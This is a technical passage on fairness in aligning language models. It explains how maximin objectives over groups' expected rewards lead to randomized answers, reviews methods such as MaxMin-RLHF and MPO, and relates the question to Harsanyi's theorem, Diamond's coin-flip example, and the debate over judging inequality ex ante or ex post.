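The reference model can also favor one group, for example by giving A a probability of 0.8 and B and C 0.1 each. At β = 0.1, the opponent gives group 2 a weight of about 0.60 and group 1 about 0.40, and the policy again gives A and B equal probabilities of about 0.47. At β = 1, the opponent puts all the weight on group 2, but this doesn't fully offset the reference model's bias toward A. Group 1's expected reward is then about 0.70 and group 2's is about 0.27.

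With a penalty, the optimal policy can be random even when maximin alone would not require it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same exponential formula for a single reward and points out that if the reference gives every option some probability, so does the optimum. Suppose the compromise, C, is worth 0.6 to each group, so that maximin alone would always give C. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the policy still gives A or B about 42 percent of the time, and each group expects 0.56 instead of 0.6. If a maximin-trained model gives one-sided answers, its developer therefore can't conclude that the groups' interests required them.

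### When a deterministic policy does as well

A policy doesn't need to randomize if a good enough compromise is available or if the prompts are varied enough. Variety helps because the usual objective averages over prompts before it takes the minimum over groups. A deterministic policy that gives group 1's preferred answer on church and group 2's on school therefore gives each group an average reward of 0.5, the same as flipping a coin for both questions.

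With N prompts and K groups, some optimal policy uses lotteries on at most K − 1 prompts, however large N is. The linear program has one constraint for each prompt, since its probabilities must add up to 1, and one for each group. By the same counting argument as before, an optimal policy exists with at most N + K − 1 positive probabilities. Each prompt needs at least one, so at most K − 1 prompts can have more than one. With two groups and three equally common questions like the one about church, the policy can side with group 1 on one, side with group 2 on another and flip a coin for the third.

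Replacing these last few lotteries with fixed responses barely changes the groups' average rewards. With two groups, 1,000 equally common prompts and rewards between 0 and 1, replacing the one remaining lottery changes each group's average by at most 0.001. If a model answers millions of different questions, randomness is hardly necessary for maximin over the overall averages, apart from what the KL penalty introduces.

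But a parent who asks only about church gains nothing from an answer that suits her group on some other subject. If the developer protects her by taking the minimum separately for each prompt, one prompt can no longer be balanced against another, and maximin again favors a lottery over answers.

The conflict also disappears if the model knows which group is asking. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, by Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, adds a description of the group to each prompt and proves that, for the KL-penalized reward objective, the best policy for the worst-off group is then the same as the ordinary best policy. The model can give each group its own best answer without lowering another group's reward. The paper therefore applies maximin instead to the error in predicting each group's preferences, which can still be higher for a group whose data is scarce or difficult.

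### How sampling and training can undo the balance

The maximin guarantee depends on the lottery's probabilities and fails if the deployed model uses different ones. In the lottery that gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3, greedy decoding gives everyone B if the first token decides between them. Group 1's expected reward then falls from 1/3 to 0, and so does the minimum. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 instead changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, which reduces the minimum to 0.2. An even lottery would keep its probabilities at the lower temperature, but greedy decoding would still always produce the same answer.

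Training can also concentrate the probabilities. In ordinary RLHF with one reward model, the exponential formula amplifies majority preferences. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer one response to another. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into odds of 1.5, and the KL-penalized optimum raises those odds to the power 1/β. If β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the odds become about 58 to 1, so the majority's choice appears 98 percent of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes this as raising the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power, and links it to the narrow range of outputs that developers see after RLHF.

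Under maximin, the opponent's weights are supposed to prevent this by keeping A and B tied, but the tie is easily broken when β is small. If β is 0.01 and a later round of training adds 0.02 to A's weighted reward while the weights stay fixed, the split between A and B goes from 50–50 to 88–12.

Researchers disagree about how far the KL penalty protects against such a collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* rules it out at the exact optimum, but a positive probability can be tiny, and real training may not reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid, and argues that when the model can't represent the ideal distribution, a small β pushes training toward a few valid answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the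 expected-reward objective itself, which the penalty counteracts but doesn't change. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes the probabilities proportional to reward. In the church example with equal weights, this would give A and B about 0.36 each and C about 0.29, so the result would no longer be the maximin lottery.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that without a KL penalty, the diversity of a model's outputs keeps declining during training, and that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. These studies examine single rewards, so they don't measure how training affects a lottery between groups, but they give a developer good reason to sample from the finished model and check the lottery's odds.

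### MaxMin-RLHF and what it measured

Chakraborty and colleagues brought maximin over expected reward into language model training in 2024. They were motivated by a proof that a policy trained on one pooled reward must fall short of a group's own best policy. The lower bound on this shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. Their objective is the KL-penalized one above, with the expectation taken over prompts as well as responses. Each update uses proximal policy optimization to train the policy only for the group that is currently worst off, so the opponent in effect puts all the weight on one group at a time. If the policy leans toward A, group 2 is worst off, so the next update pushes the policy toward B.

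The first experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. One group, with 80 percent of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the other preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model led to positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A short, positive review satisfies both groups, so the policy does not need to randomize on this task.

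The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with contrasting preferences. Each group had 30 simulated users for training and 10 for testing. The method sorted all users into the right groups after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original model. The table gives the percentage of wins for the two groups in each pair.

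| Pair | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
| Second | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| Third | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF did better for the worse-off group in every pair. It beat the 10:1 models by 8.5 to 12.4 points, but the models trained on equal groups are the closer comparison, because Chakraborty and colleagues learned their group rewards from evenly mixed users. Against those models, the gains were 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. With 50 prompts, one prompt is worth about 2 points, so the smaller gains could easily be chance. *SharedRep-RLHF* later addressed the harder case, in which the minority supplies little data and its reward model is therefore poor.

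The win rates are averages for each group, so they don't show whether a typical answer was acceptable to both groups or whether some answers pleased one group and some the other. Measuring expected ex post welfare would distinguish these two cases.

### Later methods

MaxMin-RLHF requires a fresh round of reinforcement learning. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid this by combining models that developers have already trained for one objective each. If π_k is the KL-penalized best policy for objective k, the maximin policy is proportional to

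$$\prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k}$$

This follows from the exponential formula, in which each π_k is the reference probability times the exponential of its own reward divided by β. Multiplying the policies therefore adds their weighted rewards, and only the weights still have to be found.

Multiplying the two models' probabilities has a different effect from choosing one of the models at random. In the church example with β = 0.1, the model trained for either group alone gives C only about 0.25 percent of the time, so choosing between them at random does too. The product gives C 16 percent of the time, because it favors responses that have some probability under both models over responses that have almost none under one of them.

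Wang and colleagues also tackle the arbitrary zero points. If one objective's rewards are always the lowest, maximin largely ignores the others, so they first subtract from each objective's rewards the quantity

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

With this correction, adding a constant to an objective's rewards has no effect, but doubling them still does. The correction is also a substantive choice, because two reasonable ways of setting the zero can give opposite odds. When β is small, the subtracted quantity is close to the objective's best reward, so the rule compares how far each group falls short of its favorite answer. Take A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 0.5) again, with a uniform reference and β = 0.1. A's probability is 1/3 without the correction. It rises to about 2/3 with the correction, because group 1 loses 1 when B comes up, while group 2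 loses only 0.5 when A does.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5-7B to be helpful, harmless and humorous, and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare the results with the reference model. With β = 0.5, the lowest of the three win rates, again a minimum of averages, was 53.1 percent for MPO and 46.1 percent for MaxMin-RLHF. With β = 0.1, it was 46.3 percent for MPO and 44.6 percent for MaxMin-RLHF, so both methods did worse on their weakest objective than the model they started from. The weight on humor was close to zero at that setting because the harmless model already scored well on humor.

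Son, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and solve the game while it writes. For each block of tokens, their method estimates the expected reward on each objective if the response continues in a given way, solves for the opponent's weights and draws the next block from the exponential formula. Because the method solves the game again at every block, the minimum applies to the rewards expected given what the model has already written. Once the model has begun to argue for keeping church as a household rule, group 2's expected reward is low, so the weights shift toward group 2 for the rest of that response. Near the end, expected rewards are almost the same as realized ones.

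The practical version samples several candidate blocks from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest weighted value, rather than drawing from the lottery. If each block were a complete response and the candidates included A, B and C from the church example, it would choose A or B, which tie at 0.5, over C, which has 0.4. The only randomness would come from sampling the candidates and from how the software breaks the tie.

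Unlike the earlier studies, Son and colleagues scored individual responses. They took each response's lowest reward across the objectives and counted how often it beat the lowest reward of the reference model's response to the same prompt. Using the small open model Gemma 2 2B, their method won more than 70 percent of the time on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and more than 57 percent on one with five objectives. It consistently beat decoding with equal weights, though both methods' lowest rewards fell as the number of objectives rose to ten. The results suggest that maximizing a minimum of expectations can also improve individual answers, probably because one answer can be both helpful and harmless. They provide little evidence about questions on which the groups want opposite things.

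*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) tested how much randomizing adds in loans, hiring and sepsis care. It compared fixed cutoffs, such as lending to everyone above a certain credit score, with rules that make approval gradually more likely as the score rises. For each kind of rule, it measured the range of achievable trade-offs between the decision maker's interests and fairness, as a share of the largest conceivable range. The table shows the results on training data for rules that treat all groups alike.

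| Data | Equality between groups: fixed, random | Maximin: fixed, random |
|---|---|---|
| German loans | 0.18, 0.35 | 0.76, 0.77 |
| Home Credit loans | 0.02, 0.31 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Simulated hiring | 0.24, 0.47 | 0.81, 0.81 |

Randomizing helped a lot when fairness was defined as small differences between groups, although the gain for the German loans nearly vanished on new data, where the scores were 0.29 and 0.31. Randomizing made little difference under maximin. Gupta and colleagues prove that, in their setting, it improves the maximin trade-off only if the decision maker both gains far more from a good approval than it loses from a bad one and has interests that conflict with those of at least one group.

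Their result seems to conflict with the church example because a lending rule covers many applicants, while the church example has only one prompt. A group's expected reward from a lending rule is an average over thousands of applicants, and a fixed cutoff already approves some and rejects others. Moving the cutoff slightly changes that average slightly, so a lottery could do little more to balance the groups' rewards. A model that must answer one question about church, without knowing who is asking, can't make such adjustments.

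## Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's coin flip

Maximin over expected reward ranks a coin flip between A and B above giving everyone A. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that rules out this ranking for anyone who accepts three premises that look fairly harmless. In 1967, Peter Diamond argued that the coin flip is better and that one of the premises must therefore be wrong.

### Three premises and a weighted sum

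Harsanyi's premises rely on *expected utility theory*, the standard theory of choice under risk. It gives every outcome a number, its *utility*, so that one lottery is better than another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms behind the theory. Two of them require a ranking that covers every pair of lotteries and never runs in a circle, and a third rules out sudden jumps as probabilities change. The fourth is *independence*, the one in dispute. For any lotteries p, q and r, and any probability λ above 0,

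$$p \succ q \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \lambda p + (1-\lambda) r \;\succ\; \lambda q + (1-\lambda) r$$

where ≻ means "is better than". Mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.

Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* illustrates the axiom with a game show. The host flips a coin, and on tails you win whatever is in a locked box. On heads, a charity gives $1,000,000 to one county's schools under option 1 and to another county's schools under option 2. If you don't mind which county gets the money, you shouldn't mind which option the host uses.

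Harsanyi's theorem has these premises:

1. Each individual ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using a utility function of its own.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

The third premise is a strong form of ex ante Pareto. "Society" can be anyone who judges which lottery is better overall, such as a developer choosing a policy. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give the conclusion as a formula. If U₁ to Uₙ are the individuals' expected utilities and W is society's, there are positive weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant k such that, for every lottery p,

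$$W(p) = a_1 U_1(p) + \dots + a_n U_n(p) + k$$

### How the premises produce a sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with two people sharing fruit, and the same steps work for two groups of parents if we treat rewards as utilities. Suppose there is a possible response for every combination of rewards from 0 to 1. Let V(x₁, x₂) be society's utility for a response worth x₁ to group 1 and x₂ to group 2, and set V(0, 0) = 0, which only fixes the zero point.

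Compare two coin flips. The first gives (x₁, x₂) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, so the groups do well or badly together. The second gives (x₁, 0) on heads and (0, x₂) on tails, so they take turns. Group 1 expects x₁/2 from either coin and group 2 expects x₂/2, so both are indifferent. By Pareto, society is indifferent too. Since society also ranks lotteries by expected utility,

$$\tfrac12 V(x_1, x_2) + \tfrac12 V(0,0) = \tfrac12 V(x_1, 0) + \tfrac12 V(0, x_2)$$

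and therefore V(x₁, x₂) = V(x₁, 0) + V(0, x₂).

Now compare a certain (x₁, 0) with a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability x₁ and (0, 0) otherwise. Group 1 expects x₁ either way, and group 2 always gets 0. Both are again indifferent, so V(x₁, 0) = x₁V(1, 0). The same argument for group 2 completes the sum:

$$V(x_1, x_2) = x_1 V(1,0) + x_2 V(0,1)$$

The weights are V(1, 0) and V(0, 1). Both are positive because, compared with (0, 0), (1, 0) is better for group 1 and no worse for group 2, while (0, 1) is better for group 2 and no worse for group 1. If both weights are 1, the weighted sum is just the sum of the groups' rewards.

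The first premise means that each group cares only about its own expected reward, and Pareto makes society indifferent whenever all the groups are. Together, the first premise and Pareto imply only that social welfare depends on the list of expected rewards, so welfare could be their minimum or their product. The second premise makes welfare additive by turning a comparison of lotteries into an equation about single responses.

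An egalitarian could object to the first comparison. If x₁ and x₂ are equal, the groups always fare equally well under the first coin, while one of them always gets nothing under the second. Yet the premises require society to be indifferent between the two coins.

Harsanyi's main 1955 argument used only the first half of the Pareto premise, that society is indifferent when everyone is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the weights can then be negative. Expected ex post welfare in the church example is a case of this. No two lotteries over A, B and C give both groups the same expected rewards, so the weaker Pareto condition excludes nothing. If R₁ and R₂ are the groups' expected rewards, the expected minimum for every lottery over the three responses is

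$$2 - 2R_1 - 2R_2$$

The weights are negative because raising the expected minimum here requires using C more often, which lowers the total. The full Pareto premise rules out negative weights. Economists who judge fairness ex post, such as Marc Fleurbaey, can keep expected utility for society and give up Pareto for lotteries.

### What the utilities measure

Harsanyi saw the theorem as support for utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that its utilities need not measure well-being, because they only describe how people rank lotteries. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with none have about 3.16. Total utility is higher for the equal division, even though total well-being is the same. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out,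 a person with this utility function would also refuse a fair double-or-nothing bet on their well-being. The theorem therefore links society's attitude toward inequality with individuals' attitudes toward risk.

Sen's objection also applies to language models. A reward model learns from comparisons between individual responses, not between lotteries, so its scores don't show whether a parent would rather have a 50% chance of a perfect answer or the compromise for certain. Treating an expected reward of 0.5 as equal to a guaranteed reward of 0.5 is an extra assumption.

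The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that if two people differ in both their utilities and their beliefs, the premises contradict each other as long as the two agree on at least one ranking. The draw itself poses no problem, since the model computes the odds, but there could be one if the parents disagree about what happens next, such as whether a teenager who has to attend church will come to resent it.

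### Diamond's example

Diamond imagined one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. The government can give it to person 1 or flip a coin.

| Policy | Heads: person 1 | Heads: person 2 | Tails: person 1 | Tails: person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to person 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the church example, the first policy always gives A and the second chooses between A and B at random. Many people think the coin is better because it gives both people a chance, or what Diamond called a "fair shake". But independence implies that the two policies are equally good:

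1. The two people matter equally, so society is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1).
2. By independence, society stays indifferent if we mix each of these with (1, 0) in equal proportions.
3. An equal mixture of (1, 0) with itself is (1, 0) for certain, and an equal mixture of (0, 1) with (1, 0) is the coin flip.
4. Society is therefore indifferent between (1, 0) for certain and the coin flip.

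Someone who strictly prefers the coin must reject one of the first three steps. Step 1 only expresses equal concern, and step 3 seems to be just arithmetic. Diamond rejected step 2, so he gave up independence for social choices, though individuals could still follow it in their own choices.

In Diamond's example, unlike in the game show, what happens on tails affects who should get the good on heads. If person 1 gets the good on tails, both people have a chance if person 2 gets it on heads, but person 2 has none if person 1 gets it again. Independence doesn't let society take this into account, because it requires society to judge each side of the coin separately.

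Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, show that the conflict arises under any theory that satisfies *state dominance*, not only under expected utility theory. State dominance implies that two policies are equally good if their results are equally good however the coin lands. Here the results are identical on heads and equally good on tails.

Diamond's example has no compromise option, and adding one, C, doesn't create a disagreement between Harsanyi and Diamond. Both groups expect more from the coin than from C, so anyone who accepts ex ante Pareto must rank the coin above C. The coin also scores higher than C on Harsanyi's sum. Harsanyi and Diamond disagree about whether the coin is better than always giving A.

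### Harsanyi's reply

In 1975, Harsanyi replied that the axioms of rational choice apply to social decisions as much as to individual ones, and that lotteries don't make an allocation fairer. According to Segal, Harsanyi argued that one person still has everything and the other has nothing after the coin lands, and that the coin doesn't relieve the government of responsibility, because nothing forces it to follow the result.

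Harsanyi also argued that even if chances did matter, society would not need to create them, because accidents of birth and personal history already distribute advantages at random. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, quote him asking why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". He thought that valuing artificial lotteries would lead to absurd policies. For example, a government could use genetic engineering to reassign people's genes at random, though few people would think this made the distribution any fairer.

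Harsanyi held that people who find the sum too tolerant of inequality should give up the Pareto premise and keep the axioms of rational choice. Expected ex post welfare does this when it ranks C above the coin, even though both groups expect less from C than from the coin.

*Fairness and utilitarianism without independence* rejects Harsanyi's starting point, arguing that axioms for social decisions should come from social norms such as fairness, not from how individuals choose for themselves.

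Some reasons for using lotteries don't conflict with Harsanyi's axioms. Epstein and Segal describe the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge said the crew should have drawn lots, partly because this guards against partiality. If officials are likely to favor their friends, a lottery can lead to better decisions, and a utilitarian can value it for that reason. Diamond's claim is stronger, because he thought the coin was better even when the official was impartial.

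### A welfare function that favors the coin

Epstein and Segal showed that one can drop independence without giving up on precise rules for social choice. They kept Harsanyi's other assumptions, including strong Pareto, and replaced independence with two axioms:

- *Mixture symmetry*: if p and q are equally good, choosing p with probability λ and q otherwise is as good as choosing q with probability λ and p otherwise.
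- *Randomization preference*: if p and q are equally good for society, but one person strictly prefers p and another strictly prefers q, an equal mixture is strictly better than either.

Independence implies the first axiom and contradicts the second. Together, the two axioms make a fair coin the best mixture of p and q in cases like Diamond's.

Epstein and Segal proved that a social ranking meets their conditions exactly when a certain kind of quadratic function of people's expected utilities represents it. The function must rise with each person's expected utility, and if two lists of expected utilities are equally good, their average must be better than either. A simple example for two people is

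$$W = u_1 + u_2 + b\,u_1 u_2, \qquad b > 0$$

where u₁ and u₂ are expected utilities. The product is larger when the two are closer together, so b sets how much equality of prospects counts. In the church example, a policy that gives A with probability a and B otherwise has u₁ = a and u₂ = 1 − a, so

$$W = 1 + b\,a(1-a)$$

This is highest at a = 1/2, however small b is. The table compares the policies for three values of b, including b = 0, which gives Harsanyi's sum.

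| Policy | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Always C | 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.44 |

C scores higher than A when b is above 1.25, but it never scores higher than the coin, because the function satisfies Pareto. The coin's advantage over A comes entirely from taking expectations before applying the function. If we instead apply the function to each response and then average, the coin scores 1, the same as A.

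### Why not flip again?

Suppose the coin lands on A. If the developer evaluates the situation afresh, always giving A scores 1 and another flip scores 1 + b/4, so another flip looks better. The same is true after the second flip and every later one, so the developer never gives an answer. (This differs from a user regenerating a response she dislikes, because here the developer's own idea of fairness calls for the new draw.)

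Epstein and Segal respond that the developer shouldn't evaluate the situation afresh. Group 2 had an equal chance and lost, so the groups no longer have equal claims. Their rule is to rank the remaining options by how good the whole original plan would have been with each of them. In the church example, the plan had a half chance of B, which gives (0, 1). If the developer now chooses an option worth (u₁, u₂), the plan's expected rewards are u₁/2 and (1 + u₂)/2. Putting these into W, subtracting a constant and doubling gives the function to use after the coin lands on A:

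$$W^* = \left(1 + \tfrac{b}{2}\right) u_1 + u_2 + \tfrac{b}{2}\,u_1 u_2$$

Group 1 now has the larger weight. The score is 1 + b/2 for giving A and 1 + 3b/8 for flipping again, so the developer keeps the result.

This consistency can mean that the loser of a lottery gets no compensation because she could have won. In another of their examples, two people need one indivisible unit of health, worth 10, and society also has two units of money to divide. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. Welfare is the product of the two people's expected utilities, and the best plan is to flip a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. After person 1 wins the health, the original function is higher if person 2 gets all the money, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. The updated function, u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, is 172 for the equal split and 156 for compensating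 person 2, so the money is still split equally.

The same reasoning answers Harsanyi's example about genes. Before birth, people have equal claims to good genes, and a natural lottery then assigns them. After that their claims are no longer equal, so a second draw would reduce welfare. Epstein and Segal add that the utilitarian sum itself has odd consequences here. Suppose doctors could exchange organs between people at no cost or risk. A utilitarian society would be indifferent between leaving organ failure where it occurs and forcing a randomly chosen healthy person to swap organs with the patient.

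Their answer leaves open which past draws count. Suppose one of two people must go to war, and they differ only in eye color, one green and the other blue. A rule that always drafts the green-eyed person also looks random from before their birth. Epstein and Segal say that a new lottery is better only if society is still indifferent about whom to draft, but their model doesn't settle whether it is. A developer who always gave A could similarly say that any parent might have been born into group 1. Parents in group 2 would hardly accept this, but the axioms alone don't show why those parents are right.

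Son and colleagues' decoding method has a version of the flip-again problem. When it recalculates the groups' weights partway through a response, it ignores the answers the model might have given, so a group that had a fair chance and lost still gains weight.

### Counting fairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome argued that if a fair procedure matters, we should include it in the description of the outcome, which lets us prefer the coin and keep independence. Suppose the loser suffers a harm of d when the government hands the good to someone else, but not when she loses a fair toss. Giving the good to person 1 is then worth (1, −d), with a sum of 1 − d, while either result of the coin has a sum of 1, so a utilitarian would choose the coin. The derivation now fails at step 3, because an equal mixture of two arbitrary awards is not a fair toss.

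Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, builds this idea into Harsanyi's theorem. He applies the axioms to lotteries over procedures, and treats a procedure that gives person 1 the good with probability a as a single option. People's utilities for procedures need not be linear in a. In Karni's example, person 1's utility is √a and person 2's is √(1 − a). These sum to 1 if either person gets the good for certain and to about 1.41 under a fair coin. Social welfare is still a sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but it is higher with the coin flip than with either certain outcome.

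This may make independence too easy to satisfy. If we can redescribe the outcomes whenever a preference violates the axiom, no preference can violate it. A developer who liked a 60–40 lottery could say that an answer drawn at those odds is a better kind of answer. To prevent this, we need a separate account of which features of a procedure can count as part of an outcome. One attempt is Broome's theory of claims, on which unfairness wrongs the person whose claim goes unmet. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description but question whether one can always redescribe them without contradiction. For example, expected utility theory normally allows any outcome to occur for certain, but "person 1 won a fair toss" can't be certain before a fair toss.

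Karni also gives an example that he credits to the economist Mark Machina. A mother has two children and one ticket to Disney World. She can flip a coin in another room and announce the result, or flip it in front of them. The odds are the same, but she may prefer the second procedure because the children can see that it is fair. A language model samples its answer out of sight, so a parent who receives A can't tell whether the model could have answered B. If the value of a fair procedure depends on people knowing about it, ordinary sampling provides little of that value, and reward models trained on responses don't measure it.

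### How much a half chance is worth

Harsanyi, Diamond, and Epstein and Segal all assume that a half chance of a good is worth half as much to a person as the good itself. Bradley and Stefánsson drop this assumption. In the church example, they compare the coin's *certainty equivalent* with A's *equality equivalent*. The certainty equivalent is the reward that a parent would find exactly as good as the coin if she got it for certain. The equality equivalent is the reward that would be exactly as good for society as A if both groups got it. If all parents have the same attitude to risk and society respects ex ante Pareto, the coin is better than A exactly when its certainty equivalent is higher than A's equality equivalent.

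If parents care only about expected reward, the coin's certainty equivalent is 0.5. A's equality equivalent is also 0.5 under Harsanyi's sum, which explains the tie. It is about 0.41 under the quadratic function with b = 1, and 0 under the minimum.

Now suppose parents dislike risk so much that a half chance of the good is worth only a quarter of the good to them. *Rank-dependent* utility theory, an alternative to expected utility theory, gives this result if people weight a chance p as p². The coin's certainty equivalent falls to 0.25. The sum and the quadratic function with b = 1 now rank A above the coin. The minimum still ranks the coin above A, but it now ranks C above both, since 0.4 is more than 0.25. Whether randomizing is better than compromising therefore depends on users' attitudes to risk as well as on how good the compromise is.

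Bradley and Stefánsson argue that chances are goods with diminishing value, like money, so going from no chance to a half chance is worth more than going from a half chance to certainty. If a half chance is worth 0.6, the coin gives the two groups a total of 1.2, and even a utilitarian would prefer it to A. As evidence, they cite people's tendency to avoid bets with unknown odds, which they explain by this attitude to chances. They also make the more controversial claim that a chance is good for a person whether or not she wants it. They accept that, as a consequence, a utilitarian should sometimes give better odds to people who like risk more.

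### The side that maximin takes

Maximin over expected reward fits Diamond's view, and it violates independence even when the options aren't tied. C has a minimum of 0.4 and A has a minimum of 0, so C ranks higher. Mixing each equally with B gives expected rewards of (0.2, 0.7) for C and (0.5, 0.5) for A. The minimums are now 0.2 and 0.5, so the ranking reverses. By contrast, RLHF with a single reward model that weighted the groups equally would fit Harsanyi's view, apart from the KL penalty, because its objective is linear in the probabilities.

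Maximin satisfies part of Harsanyi's Pareto premise. If both groups expect more from one policy, maximin ranks that policy higher, which is why it ranks the coin above C. But maximin doesn't satisfy the strong version of the premise. It ranks A no higher than a response worth (0, 0), even though A is better for group 1 and no worse for group 2.

Maximin also differs from Epstein and Segal's approach when the groups' gains are unequal. Suppose the only responses are A, worth (1, 0), and B, worth (0, 0.5). Maximin gives A a probability of 1/3, while the quadratic function gives it 3/4 when b = 2 and 1 when b is at or below 1. In Diamond's example the two people gain equally, so both rules lead to a fair coin and the example can't be used to choose between them.

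## Whether inequality should be judged before or after the draw

Harsanyi and Diamond disagreed about whether flipping a coin between A and B is better than always giving A. The compromise response, C, raises a different problem, and it divides people who already agree that equality matters. Consider three claims about the church question:

- *Aversion to inequality*: a response worth (0.4, 0.4) is better than one worth (1, 0) or (0, 1).
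- *Ex ante Pareto*: if both groups expect more from one policy than from another, it is the better policy.
- *Social expected utility*: society ranks policies by the expected value of one utility function over responses.

Nobody can consistently accept inequality aversion, social expected utility and ex ante Pareto together. Inequality aversion makes C better than both A and B. The coin always produces A or B, so its expected social utility is an average of two numbers lower than C's, and social expected utility therefore ranks C above the coin. But each group expects 0.5 from the coin and 0.4 from C, so ex ante Pareto ranks the coin above C.

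As in Diamond's example, the conflict requires only *dominance*, not all of expected utility theory. Dominance is the principle that one policy is better than another if its result is better whatever the outcome of the draw.

Utilitarians avoid the conflict by rejecting aversion to inequality and ranking A above C, because A has the higher sum. *Ex ante egalitarians* keep Pareto and give up dominance. *Ex post egalitarians* keep dominance but don't apply Pareto to lotteries.

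### Equal prospects

An ex ante egalitarian computes each group's expected reward, then applies a welfare function that favors equality to those expectations, such as maximin or Epstein and Segal's quadratic function. Both functions rank the coin above C, even though they rank every answer the coin can produce below C.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, illustrates how odd ex ante egalitarianism can look. Suppose a change in the climate will either help the extreme latitudes and hurt the low ones, or do the reverse. Either way, well-being will be distributed much worse than without the change. But if nobody knows which scenario will occur, everyone's expected well-being may be no lower than before. An ex ante egalitarian would have to call the change harmless while knowing that it will be a catastrophe.

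The two kinds of egalitarian can also disagree when neither option is better for everyone. Mongin and Pivato describe an example from Adler and Sanchirico in which one policy always gives two people 3 and 1, while another uses a fair coin to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The total is always 4. The second policy has more equal expected rewards, 2 each, but its results are always less equal. Adler and Sanchirico judge policies by their results, writing that policymakers "should focus on the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects".

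The best argument for ex ante egalitarianism is that the people affected agree with it. If expected reward captures what parents want, no parent in either group would choose C over the coin before the draw. A developer who uses C anyway lowers everyone's prospects, so she can't justify her choice as protecting the prospects of the worse-off group.

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force reasoned ex ante in 2009, when it recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties. It judged that for each woman the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Routine screening would have prevented some early deaths, but nobody could tell in advance which women it would save.

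*Ex ante* equality is also enough to make some unequal treatment acceptable. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) gives the example of randomized experiments, in which everyone has the same chance of each treatment but people receive different ones. This example is weaker support than it may seem, because experiments need that difference in treatment to be informative. A developer learns nothing from a coin flip between A and B unless someone follows up on the answers. The same work quotes the economists Atkinson and Stiglitz as remarking that some people would find the *ex ante* criterion unconstitutional as a basis for taxation.

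### The equally-distributed equivalent

A simple ex post egalitarian method is to take the square root of each group's reward, add the results for each response, and average over the draw. The square root is concave, so gains count for more when they go to whoever has less. But this method also penalizes risk when there is no inequality. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give a response worth (1, 1) or one worth (0, 0). Each group's expected reward is 0.5, and the two groups always receive the same reward. The expected sum of square roots is 1 for this policy and about 1.26 for C, so C ranks higher. Fleurbaey asks why a concern about inequality should override what everyone prefers when no inequality can arise.

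His solution is to convert each response's rewards into an *equally-distributed equivalent*. This is the reward that, if every group received it, would be exactly as good for society as the actual rewards. For a concave function φ and n groups, a standard formula is

$$e(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \varphi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(u_i)\right)$$

where φ⁻¹ reverses φ. A policy's score is the expected value of e. With the square root, the average for A is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and squaring it gives 0.25. Giving everyone A is therefore as good as giving both groups 0.25. (Bradley and Stefánsson's equality equivalent is the same idea.) If both groups get the same reward, the equivalent is just that reward.

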